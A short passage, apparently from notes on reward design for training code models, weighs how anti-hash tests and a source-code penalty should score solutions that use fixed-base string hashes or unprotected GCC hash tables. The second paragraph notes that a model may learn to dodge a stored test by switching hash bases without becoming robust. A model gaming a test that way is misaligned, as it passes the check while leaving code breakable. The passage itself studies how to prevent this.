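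The two sides resemble those in the contestants' dispute over programs with predictable random numbers, but in training it also matters what the model learns from a test. A Thue-Morse string breaks every program that hashes strings modulo 2^64, so a model can pass this test only by changing its method. Since that is the lesson the test is meant to teach, there is a strong case for letting it decide the reward.

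Some collisions work only for one particular base and modulus. A model trained on a stored test against base 31 may simply learn to use 37, which a hacker could break just as easily. To treat both bases alike, the system would have to attack each new attempt separately during training. That would take a lot of computation, and attempts at the same problem would be tested differently, so one could score lower just because its attacker was luckier. It seems better to read the base from the source code and apply the same small penalty to every program that doesn't choose it at random.

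CodeHacker's anti-hash generator applied to only about 0.4% of submissions, which suggests that few rewards depend on this choice. But that generator handles only polynomial string hashes, and programs that use GCC's hash tables without protection are probably much more common. The same multiples of a prime can slow many of those programs at once.
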